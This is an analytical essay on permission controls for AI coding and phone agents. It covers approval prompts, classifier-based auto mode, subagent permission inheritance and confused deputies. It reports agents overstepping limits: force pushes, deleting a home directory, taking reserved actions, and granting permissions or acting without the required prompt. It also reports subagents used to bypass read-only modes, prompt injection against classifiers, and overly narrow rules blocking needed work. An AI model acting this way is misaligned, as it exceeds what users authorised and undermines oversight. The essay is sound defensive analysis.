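Agents often reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024, instead of raw API requests. The application that the user runs, such as a coding agent, is the host. Inside it, a client manages the connection to each server, which offers tools such as "redeploy this service". MCP leaves human confirmation to the host and its client.

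The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), in its current revision of July 28, 2026, says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. Applications should also present confirmation prompts and show clearly when the model uses a tool. The sentence about a human in the loop has not changed since the November 2024 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2024), although agents have become far more capable of working alone.

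In technical standards, a capitalized MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for good reason. A harness that runs tools without asking anybody can therefore still comply with the protocol. The same document also lets applications choose how users interact with tools.

The protocol's overview has a stricter-sounding rule that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the specification gives such words their formal meaning only in capitals. The overview also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The binding duties on servers, marked with a capitalized MUST, are to validate tool inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. Servers can do all of this without knowing whether a person is present.

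A tool call does not show the server whether anyone was asked to approve it. The call contains the tool's name and inputs, along with required metadata about the protocol version, the client software and the features the client supports, but no record of approval. Adding an approval field would not solve the problem, because the client would fill it in and the server could not verify it.

The protocol does let a server request more input before it runs a tool. The client then sends the call again with the answer. The specification's example is a request for a GitHub username, but a server could use the same mechanism to ask whether the user wants to delete a volume. This would be better than a label, because the server could refuse to delete anything until an answer arrived. But the answer is data from the client containing the word "accept", and a client with no user present could send the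 same data automatically.

A server can annotate a tool as destructive. Railway relies on these annotations and notes that clients which respect them will prompt the user. But the protocol requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A malicious server could describe a destructive tool as harmless, and a client that prompted only for tools annotated as destructive would run it without asking.

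Abdelwahab recommends Railway's hosted MCP server partly because it offers a fixed set of tools, which he says makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". That is true only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. Railway had left deletion tools out of an earlier version of its MCP server to reduce the risk of a coding agent running something destructive. But the PocketOS agent sent its request straight to the API, so leaving out those tools didn't restrict it.

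## When no person answers the prompt

Even when a request reaches an approval prompt, the answer may not come from a person. In a headless run, the software must decide alone. Some products pass the decision to a second model, and an agent that operates a phone can press "Allow" itself. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 70% let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

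### Runs with nobody at the screen

Three coding agents handle an unanswered prompt quite differently. The third, Cortex Code, comes from the data company Snowflake.

| Product and setting | What happens to an action that needs approval |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, headless, default settings | The harness denies it and the run continues |
| Claude Code, headless, with a program set up to answer prompts | The run waits for that program |
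| Codex, headless, default settings | A read-only sandbox blocks any change |
| Cortex Code, scheduled task | The task stalls |
| Cortex Code, scheduled task, tool approved earlier | The action runs |
| Any of the three with its checks bypassed | The action runs, though Claude Code and Cortex Code make a few exceptions |

Denial protects the user's data but can leave a job half done. If an agent is allowed to edit a configuration file but not restart the service, the new settings will go unused, and the user won't find out until later. Anthropic offers an option for unattended runs that denies the request and tells the model nobody can approve it, so that the model doesn't keep trying.

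Snowflake recommends leaving approvals on overnight because a stalled task is safer than a runaway agent. To avoid stalls, it suggests running a new task once while somebody is present to approve the tools it needs, so that later runs proceed without prompts. But that approval applies to the tool however the agent later uses it, so an agent with standing permission to query a database can delete yesterday's orders as well as count them.

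Codex relies on a fixed boundary instead. According to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*, a headless run can only read files unless the developer explicitly grants it more permissions. This is the easiest of the defaults to reason about because the developer doesn't have to predict which actions will trigger a prompt.

Headless runs can also skip questions that aren't about a particular action. Claude Code normally asks whether the user trusts a new folder, since a project can contain hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set points. In a headless run it doesn't ask, and by default it runs the project's hooks and connects to the outside tool servers the project lists. For scripts, Anthropic recommends a "bare" mode that ignores both, and it plans to make that mode the default.

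Claude Code uses a timed approval prompt for one kind of action, deleting a critical directory such as the user's home folder. The prompt appears when the agent attempts this in a terminal session with routine prompts turned off, and the user has two minutes to respond. If nobody does, Claude Code denies the deletion and the agent continues working. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code denies further attempts without showing a prompt.

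### The order of checks in the Claude Agent SDK

Developers can build their own agents on Claude Code's harness with the Claude Agent SDK, a software toolkit. It has no screen of its own, so the developer decides who or what answers. Anthropic lists six steps for each tool call. Suppose an agent asks to delete the old draft with a shell command:

1. **Hooks.** The developer's own hook can deny the deletion. If it allows the deletion, the next two steps still apply.
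2. **Deny rules.** A matching rule blocks the call in every mode.
3. **Ask rules.** A matching rule sends the call straight to step 6, even in the mode that bypasses prompts.
4. **Permission mode.** Bypass mode approves nearly everything that gets this far. A mode for accepting edits approves the deletion if the draft is inside the working folder. The default mode passes the call on.
5. **Allow rules.** A matching rule approves the call.
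6. **The callback.** The harness runs a function the developer has written, which might message a person or apply a rule of its own. If the developer has supplied no callback, the harness denies the call. A mode called `dontAsk` skips the callback and denies the call.

In Anthropic's toolkit, the callback runs last, so it never receives a call that an earlier step has approved. If a developer puts a human confirmation in the callback and then adds the tool to the list of allowed tools, calls to that tool no longer trigger the confirmation. The toolkit issues a warning about this in some configurations, and Anthropic advises putting checks that must always run in a hook.

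The list of allowed tools sets which tools run without approval, but it doesn't make the other tools unavailable. If a developer lists only the file-reading tool and turns on bypass mode, the harness will also approve shell commands and edits, even though the developer may have expected a read-only agent. The developer needs a deny rule to restrict the agent.

### A classifier in place of the user

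Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, so a person no longer answers most prompts.

Anthropic justifies the change partly by how people answered prompts before it. Users accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may judge better when asked about a whole approach, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

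Most actions don't reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without this check, on the reasoning that users can inspect the edits through version control. It sends most other actions to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. It also suspends any saved permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip review.

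The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own prose, so the agent can't influence the classifier by writing that the user has already agreed. It also removes the results of tool calls, which is where injected text would arrive. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content. Removing this text also removes some useful information. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

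The review has two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to err towards blocking and gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. If it flags the action, the second stage re-examines the same material with step-by-step reasoning, and that verdict stands.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives a refusal and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A headless run has no user to ask, so in Anthropic's original design the harness terminated the run at that point. According to the current manual, the action stays blocked and the run continues.

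### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees, 52 real "overeager" actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overeager actions let through | Data-sending attempts let through |
|---|---|---|---|
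| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic chose convenience, which is reasonable enough for a feature meant to replace constant prompts, but a company worried about its production systems might prefer the tradeoff in the first row.

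The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 actions also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had approved. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the agent tried a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The request was related to that action but did not authorise it. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

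The current manual is stricter and requires a user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch a force push would overwrite, to clear a block. "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval normally covers one action. Anthropic has not since published a new miss rate on real overeager actions, so it is unclear how much the stricter wording helps.

The classifier also treats a user's "don't push" as a reason to block. But it rereads that boundary from the conversation each time, so the boundary is lost if the harness drops the message when shortening a long conversation to save space. A deny rule would still apply in that case.

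Anthropic published further tests in August 2026. The largest compared auto mode with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts in a coding session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Only six testers refused a command that auto mode allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence so far that people habituate to approval prompts, although it compares different people at different points in a session, not the same people over time.

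The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own data at stake, so developers are probably more careful with their own projects than the 13.6% figure suggests. Yan's participants and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused far more often, though in much shorter sessions. Even allowing for such differences, the gap of 75 percentage points is large enough that auto mode is very likely better than a typical user at handling obvious dangers.

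Other results from the same announcement are weaker. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and a model graded the sessions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

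Auto mode does much worse when requests are unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. This was partly because many risky changes were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier doesn't review. The tasks were chosen to be hard, so the figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, but it suggests that the classifier is weakest where a careful person would ask the user what they meant.

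Evidence on how well auto mode resists prompt injection is conflicting. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no classifier, so the test mainly shows that the models themselves resisted those attacks. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the security researcher Rehberger later reported attacks on auto mode that succeeded in three or four runs out of five.

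OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex has a narrower job because it checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. If the review fails or times out, Codex blocks the action. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it checks and that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often. The 99% approval rate is no more informative than the 93% rate was for people.

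### Agents that answer their users' prompts

Some agents work by looking at a screen and tapping on it. On a phone, they encounter permission pop-ups meant for the owner, and the phone cannot distinguish an agent's tap on "Allow" from the owner's. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), a study from four universities in China, Hong Kong and Japan, measured how agents respond to these pop-ups.

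The researchers gave four models 67 ordinary Android tasks, such as setting an alarm. At the third step of each task, an app requested a permission in a pop-up. Each model ran each task once with each of four kinds of request, for a total of 1,072 trials. The agents' instructions didn't mention permissions. Three outside experts checked the labels and disputed only one of the requests classed as necessary. The table combines the study's results for five apps.

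| Kind of request | Example from the Clock app | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL | Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the task | Notifications, so that alarms can alert the user | 100% | 96% | 74% | 68% |
| Minor convenience | Location, to update time zones | 71% | 74% | 39% | 43% |
| Irrelevant | Contacts, to share alarms with friends | 69% | 57% | 32% | 22% |
| Highly sensitive | Microphone, to stop alarms by voice | 67% | 38% | 9% | 12% |

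Across the four models, agents granted 44% of the requests that they should have refused or referred to the user. Gemini treated minor convenience requests and highly sensitive ones almost the same. GPT-5 was more careful but also refused a third of the permissions its tasks needed. Newer versions of these models may do better. Some users would be happy to grant the convenience requests, but the agents had no instructions to decide that for them.

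The agents' decisions depended heavily on the requesting app's name and the task they were working on, neither of which should have mattered. In one experiment, a permission pop-up appeared while agents were working in the Calendar app. When the pop-up named Calendar as the requester, agents allowed it in 26 of 32 trials. When it named a music app but gave the same permission and justification, they allowed it in none. In another experiment, a pop-up from Calendar asked for access to the user's contacts in order to share playlists, an unusual request for a calendar app. Agents working on a music task allowed it in 6 of 41 trials, while agents working on a calendar task allowed it in 43 of 56.

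Extra instructions reduced unnecessary permission grants but generally reduced necessary ones too. When the researchers told agents to ask themselves whether the task really required the permission, GPT-5's unnecessary grants fell from 26% to 3%, but its necessary ones fell from 68% to 35%. A stricter four-step procedure almost eliminated unnecessary grants for every model, but necessary grants dropped to between 16% and 53%. Doubao was an exception, doing well with the stricter procedure in a smaller test on calendar tasks. The researchers suggest separating the agent that does the task from whatever grants permissions, but they did not test this.

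Coding agents could also answer their own prompts if they can type into the window where the prompts appear. Auto mode's default rules block an agent from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's interface, and treat the attempt as the agent changing its own permissions. Claude Code lets an outside tool declare that it needs a person. Calls to that tool go to the user even in auto mode, and the harness denies them in the mode that never prompts.

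### Apparent and actual control

Users may not know who is answering the prompt. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposals for letting individual users set an agent's permissions, then tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They granted each agent a few permissions, set it tasks under every available setting, and tested whether revoking a permission ended it.

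| Agent | Control on offer | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes acted without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Prompts for access to a folder | Users could not revoke access within the app, and reopened sessions kept it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | A prompt for every action that a permission covers | No way to approve in advance |
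| ChatGPT, agent mode | None for its remote browser | It opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Prompts, with optional automatic review | Review applies to every tool in the session or to none |

The Claude chatbot showed the clearest gap. Michael and Roesner set the permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", yet Claude created one without a prompt, and the browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. The inference may be right, since a user who asks for a draft presumably wants one, and a draft does little harm. But the setting is supposed to trigger a prompt, and users could stop the inference only by blocking the tool. Claude Code's auto mode infers consent in a similar way, but its users can see that it is on and turn it off.

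Michael and Roesner could not inspect the code of these products, which come from only two companies and change often. More broadly, they complain that the products offer either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users can barely control.

The academic proposals do better in theory. Michael and Roesner looked for proposals that require little effort from the user, give rules a precise formal meaning, and enforce them deterministically, without depending on a model's judgment. Twelve proposals required little effort, eleven had formal rules and twelve had deterministic enforcement, but none fully achieved all three. AC4A and PRUDENTIA came close. AC4A accepts rules in ordinary language but never defines its formal basis, while PRUDENTIA has formal rules but asks the user to make decisions on every query.

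The count of twelve for deterministic enforcement is a little high because it includes designs that ask the user. Software can apply a person's answer reliably, but the person may answer differently depending on the time of day. Michael and Roesner acknowledge the risk of fatigue and argue for stronger enforcement that depends less on users' answers.

The proposals are weaker than the commercial products at letting users change or revoke a permission later. Only six of the 21 clearly allow this, and two of those only between sessions. None has a mathematical proof that its enforcement code is correct, though Michael and Roesner consider such a proof feasible because that code is a small part of an agent. Six lack a description of the kind of attack they are meant to stop.

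### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside that category. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces.

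The article requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but generally not approval of each action. A classifier could therefore handle routine approvals if a person could still follow the work and intervene. A prompt that people accept by habit would be poor evidence of effective oversight, and a headless run that nobody can interrupt would be worse. The article is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. In most of these cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

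The 2024 text of the EU AI Act set August 2, 2026 as the date Article 14 starts to apply to most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies should use the date in the Act as amended.

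## What permissions a subagent receives

Coding agents often hand part of a job to a subagent, for example to search a large folder without filling the main conversation with results. The harness starts the subagent as a separate run of a model and must set that run's permissions. If a limit on the parent agent doesn't also apply to the subagent, the parent can bypass it by delegating. Users or developers of at least three coding agents have found this fault.

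### What a new subagent starts with

Claude Code's arrangement is the best documented. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent normally starts with instructions from its own definition file, a task message written by the parent agent, the user's and project's standing instruction files, and a snapshot of the code repository. It does not receive the user's conversation with the parent unless it is a fork, a subagent that starts with the whole conversation so far. If the user told the parent earlier to leave the archive folder alone, a subagent that isn't a fork receives that instruction only if the parent repeats it or a standing file contains it. Two built-in research subagents also skip most of the standing files.

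A subagent gets most of the parent's tools, including those from MCP servers, unless its definition narrows the list. Claude Code withholds a few tools, including the one for asking the user a question, from every subagent except a fork. A subagent that is unsure what the user meant therefore has to guess or take the problem back to its parent.

Deny rules and hooks in the user's settings also apply inside subagents. When a subagent working in the background needs approval, a prompt naming the subagent appears in the main session. If the user gives a lasting answer, such as permission for the rest of the session, Anthropic applies it to the whole session, including the parent. For example, a user who lets a test-running subagent use a command for the rest of the session also lets every other agent in the session use it.

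### Four rules for inheritance

Suppose a user puts an agent in a planning mode, where it may read files and propose changes but not make them, and asks it how to reorganise a folder of reports. The agent starts a subagent called `editor` to look for duplicates. The subagent's configuration lets it read and edit files.

Let $P$ be the parent's permissions (reading), $C$ the permissions in the subagent's configuration (reading and editing), and $T$ what the task needs (reading). Let $D$ be the harness's defaults for a new agent, which here allow it to read freely but require it to ask before editing. A harness could set the subagent's permissions $S$ by any of four rules. The last column of the table shows the reverse case, where the parent may do anything and a `reviewer` subagent's configuration permits only reading.

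| Rule | Permissions | Planning parent starts `editor` | Unrestricted parent starts `reviewer` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the parent | $S = P$ | Reads only | Does anything |
| Use the subagent's own configuration | $S = C$ | Reads and edits | Reads only |
| Start fresh | $S = D$ | Reads, and asks before editing | Reads, and asks before editing |
| Take the intersection | $S = P \cap C \cap T$ | Reads only | Reads only |

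Copying the parent's permissions preserves the planning mode but turns the cautious reviewer into an unrestricted agent. Using the subagent's own configuration keeps the reviewer restricted but loses the planning mode. Starting fresh ignores both limits and relies on a prompt, which the user may approve out of habit. It also discards earlier approvals, so the subagent has to ask for them again.

Only the intersection of the parent's permissions and the subagent's own configuration guarantees that the subagent never exceeds either. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege to delegation. But someone has to estimate what the task needs, and a wrong estimate blocks legitimate work. The rule also interferes with a common design in which the orchestrator has no edit permission because it only coordinates. Such an orchestrator can't start a subagent that can edit.

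### What current products do

In Claude Code, the parent's mode determines whether a subagent copies that mode or uses its own configuration. If the parent is in planning mode, its subagents are too, whatever their own settings, except for teammates in Claude Code's agent teams, which follow separate rules. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that planning mode blocks edits until the user approves a plan, so `editor` could not edit in that mode.

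Claude Code also passes three permissive modes from a session to its subagents: auto mode, the mode that accepts file edits, and the mode that bypasses prompts. It then ignores any stricter mode in the subagent's configuration. Because Anthropic now starts interactive sessions in auto mode, a subagent set to planning mode will run in auto mode by default. To make a subagent read-only, a developer has to remove its editing tools and its shell instead, because shell commands can also change files.

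If the parent is in manual mode, where the user approves most changes, the subagent's own mode usually applies. This can widen permissions, because a subagent set to accept edits will change files in the working folder without asking, when its parent would have asked. The exception in Claude Code is bypass mode, which a subagent can enter only if its parent is already in it. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a guide to the Agent SDK, warns that a parent in bypass mode gives its subagents full access with no prompts, even though they may have different instructions and behave less cautiously than the main agent.

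According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex subagents inherit the session's sandbox policy. A custom agent's file can set a different sandbox, but choices the user makes during the session override the file. If the user switched to read-only access during the session, `editor` would be read-only too. If the restriction came only from a configuration file, the documentation suggests that the subagent's own setting would apply. Turning off all checks during the session removes them even from a subagent whose file specifies a read-only sandbox.

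A subagent that inherits more access than its task needs can do a lot of damage. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which a user asked Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced this to an agent running with full access to the file system, which the request did not call for. Limiting the subagent to the access its task needed would have helped, but copying the parent's permissions would not have if the parent also had full access.

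According to Kiro's *Subagents*, a subagent uses the configuration of whichever agent the parent names, as if the user had run that agent directly, so the parent's own limits have little effect on it. If the parent names none, the subagent starts as Kiro's default agent, whose tools include writing files and running shell commands. Developers can restrict which agents a parent may start, which is the main way to stop a read-only agent from delegating to one that edits.

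Kiro also lets developers list trusted agents that run without prompts. If a subagent needs approval when no user is present, it fails immediately, and Kiro suggests adding it to the trusted list. Doing so removes the approval prompt for every later task the agent receives, not only for the action that failed.

Deep Agents, LangChain's toolkit for building agents, also takes a subagent's permissions from the subagent's own configuration. The developer rafael_asor quotes its documentation, which says a subagent's specification "replaces the parent's rules entirely". In rafael_asor's test, a supervisor whose only tool wrote briefs started a subagent that could search the web. A note in the subagent's input then led it to run a search that nobody had requested, and no check compared the search with the supervisor's permissions. LangChain's own coding agent offers some protection because delegation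 needs the user's approval. The user can refuse the whole task but must decide before the subagent starts.

| Product | Closest rule | Read-only parent starts `editor` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Copying for most modes, own configuration under manual mode | Reads only |
| Codex | Copying, with some room for own configuration | Reads only if the user chose this during the session |
| Kiro | Own configuration, or a fresh start if the parent names no agent | Can edit, with the prompts its own configuration requires |
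| Deep Agents | Own configuration | Can edit |

None of the four is documented as taking a full intersection. Claude Code comes closest when planning, but it doesn't narrow permissions to the task.

### Limits that did not reach the subagent

In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, planning mode used to stop the main agent from editing but not its subagents. A test in its code reproduces the fault. OpenCode passed down the restrictions stored with the parent's session, but the ban on editing was in the planning agent's own configuration, so the subagent received an empty list of restrictions.

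Developers closed this gap in 2026 by passing down everything the parent agent's configuration denied. This broke orchestrators whose configuration denied every tool except delegation, because their subagents couldn't use those tools either. A second change passed down only bans on editing. By late May both changes were in place, but an orchestrator barred from editing still couldn't use a subagent to edit.

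OrShmuel22 (2026) proposed, in *fix(task): subagent explicit edit:allow overrides parent edit:deny*, that a subagent's explicit permission to edit should override the parent's ban. The proposal was still waiting for review in late May. It passes OpenCode's existing tests for planning mode, but only because the subagents in those tests have no explicit permission to edit. The `editor` in the example has that permission, so under the proposed rule it could change files while the user believed the session was read-only.

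The rule "this agent may not edit" is ambiguous. It should bind every subagent if it expresses a user's wish, but only the orchestrator if it expresses a division of labour. OpenCode already prevents subagents from overriding denials stored with the parent's session. Storing planning mode's restrictions there would let an orchestrator give up tools without taking them away from its subagents.

Other products have had similar gaps. In the Cursor support forum thread *Ask mode uses a subagent to bypass restrictions of Ask mode*, a user reported that a subagent had connected to a database and run requests while the session was in a read-only mode. Cursor replied that the restriction should apply to subagents too and that it had seen similar reports, then asked for details to reproduce the problem.

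PilotDeck, another harness, has fixed its version of the gap. The change, *fix(permission): close plan-mode bypass via subagent and bash ask path*, gives a parent agent in plan mode an exploration subagent instead of a general-purpose one. It also denies any command that would change something during planning. Previously, the harness could ask the user to approve such a command. The new rule is stricter than those in most products, but a user who has asked for a plan has little reason to approve changes while the agent is still planning.

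Another fault was in Anthropic's manual, which stated that subagents started by Claude Code's dynamic workflows always run in the mode that accepts edits, whatever the session's mode. *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs*, by the security company PromptArmor, reported in June 2026 that these subagents used the session's mode instead. In a session with prompts bypassed, they could therefore run shell commands and reach the network without approval. In a manual session, they would have been more restricted than documented. PromptArmor confirmed the fault in version 2.1.168 but did not report a fix, and advised organisations on how to turn workflows off.

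### Approvals that got lost

Harnesses have also dropped approvals that should have carried over. In OpenCode, a subagent could ask for permission to read a folder outside the project even after the user had granted it to the parent. remorses (2026), in *fix(session): merge per-call tool rules into session permission*, traced this to the harness, which gave the subagent the correct rules but then replaced the whole list when it added restrictions on two tools. The fix, merged on June 8, 2026, adds the new restrictions to the existing list.

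Losing a limit can be more serious than losing an approval, because it can lead to lost files, while a lost approval usually means one more prompt. But repeated prompts add to approval fatigue, and in a headless run the subagent may fail. According to OpenCode's release note, subagent sessions now preserve the parent's denials as well as its folder permissions, so the same mistake may also have removed limits. Codex made a related change, *fix(subagents) share execpolicy by default*, which gives subagents the parent's rules on commands.

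### When the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's

A subagent with the right permissions can still do something the user never requested. Suppose the user asks which branches of a project are out of date, and the orchestrator tells a subagent to delete them. In the subagent's conversation, the orchestrator's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be. A reviewer who sees only that conversation sees an agent carrying out a clear request to delete branches, and can't tell that the user had only asked a question.

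Restrictions can be lost in the same way when an orchestrator restates a task. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this constraint drift, meaning that safety limits lose their practical effect as agents delegate and coordinate.

Xu and colleagues measured how often this leads to unauthorized actions. They wrote 600 ordinary office tasks, each with some actions the user had reserved. In one, the agents had to check supplier payments and prepare a batch, but issue nothing until the user approved. The tools for issuing payments were available throughout, and no attacker was involved.

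On average across five models, single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks and networks of equal agents in 0.7%. Hierarchies, in which supervisors divide the work among subagents, did so in 11.7%. The rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three, although the deeper hierarchies also had more workers and more handoffs. Developers have a reason to accept this risk, because hierarchies completed 97% of tasks, compared with about 86% for the other arrangements.

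When a restriction was lost, it was usually lost at the first handoff, even in the deepest hierarchies. But these losses don't explain most of the unauthorized actions. With the model Qwen3.7 Plus in a three-level hierarchy, workers took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, while a judging model found the restriction weakened or missing in only 1.3%. The judge missed about a sixth of such losses in a comparison with human ratings, which is far too few to explain the difference. Most of these workers apparently had the restriction and acted anyway. Repeating the user's limits in every task message would therefore fail to prevent many of the unauthorized actions.

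GPT-5.6 Sol showed the reverse pattern. It lost the restriction in 45% of multi-agent runs, yet its hierarchies took reserved actions in only 1% of tasks, since its workers were cautious without being told. When Xu and colleagues kept Sol as the orchestrator but used the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano for the workers, the rate rose to 24.9%, compared with an average of about 9% for hierarchies made up entirely of Nano. Testing either model alone would not have revealed the combination's higher rate, and companies have a financial reason to use such combinations. The tasks ran in simulated workplaces and did not include coding, so the rates may not carry over to coding agents.

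### Checks at delegation and on return

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions for the user and checks a subagent's work before it starts and after it finishes. The first check compares the proposed task with the user's messages and can refuse it. Anthropic put a check here because this is the last point at which the task can be recognised as the orchestrator's own idea. In the branch example, the classifier could detect that the user had asked for a list but the orchestrator was ordering a deletion.

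The classifier's check at delegation can miss a task that is reasonable but vague. "Tidy up the branches" might pass, and the subagent might then take it to mean deleting them. The classifier also reviews the subagent's individual actions, using the main session's block and allow rules, but by Anthropic's account it may lack the context to tell whether the user wanted the task. Omissions are also hard to spot at delegation. If the user said to keep one branch and the task message leaves out that instruction, the message contains nothing dangerous.

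When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, to catch a subagent that began with a legitimate task but encountered a prompt injection while working. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the subagent's report but still delivers the report. The parent can then distrust the findings, but the warning can't undo actions the subagent has already taken, such as deleting a branch. A subagent that returns a false conclusion without taking any suspicious action is harder to catch, because its list of actions looks normal. The error rates in Anthropic's account of auto mode cover actions, not these handoff checks.

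Claude Code also scans every subagent's report for text that imitates the harness's own messages or mentions permission settings. It marks such text but doesn't judge whether it is malicious. The parent also sees a header stating that any approval claimed in the report carries no authority from the user. A message from one agent can't answer another agent's approval prompt or change its permission settings. Messages relayed from other sessions no longer carry the user's authority, a change announced in the June release notes (Anthropic, 2026).

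Xu and colleagues tested a more thorough approach that checks every tool call against the user's original request. A separate model reads the request once and writes a rule for each tool that allows it immediately, allows it after further approval, or forbids it. Software then applies these rules regardless of how the agents have since restated the task. They compared this with a version in which each agent passes a copy of the rules to its subagents and may make that copy stricter but not looser. That version resembles the intersection rule, with the delegating agent estimating what the task needs.

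Passing narrowed rules down the chain eliminated unauthorized actions, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required and lowered task completion by up to 36 percentage points. The delegating agents could not predict what later steps would need, so they restricted permissions too much. Checking calls against the original request blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and reduced unauthorized actions with every model, though it did not eliminate them. The experiment automatically approved any call that needed confirmation, so a user who refused some of those calls could have prevented more unauthorized actions. A harness that limits subagents to what a task needs would therefore do better to determine those needs once, from the user's own words, than to let each agent estimate them for the next.

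## Confused deputies: legitimate authority used for the wrong party

An agent that follows instructions planted in an email is a confused deputy, because it uses its user's authority on behalf of the sender. This problem is decades older than AI agents. Operating-system designers found a remedy, but it only partly carries over to agents.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977. Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. (A compiler translates source code into a form a machine can run.) A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output.

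Tymshare also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT in SYSX, the compiler's own directory. Staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory. SYSX also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system opened the file, and the output overwrote the billing records.

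The operating system did check this access, so complete mediation would not have helped. It checked the compiler's authority, even though the customer had chosen the file.

Hardy considers several repairs and rejects them all. The compiler can't refuse to write to other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse to write anywhere in SYSX, because some people may have legitimate access to that directory. Blocking only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written, but became unsafe when staff gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. Developers can create the same problem by connecting a payment tool to an agent that already reads strangers' emails.

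The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the license for its own directory, and it had no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added an operation that let a program choose between them. A request to open BILL on the customer's authority would then fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection.

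### Ambient authority and capabilities

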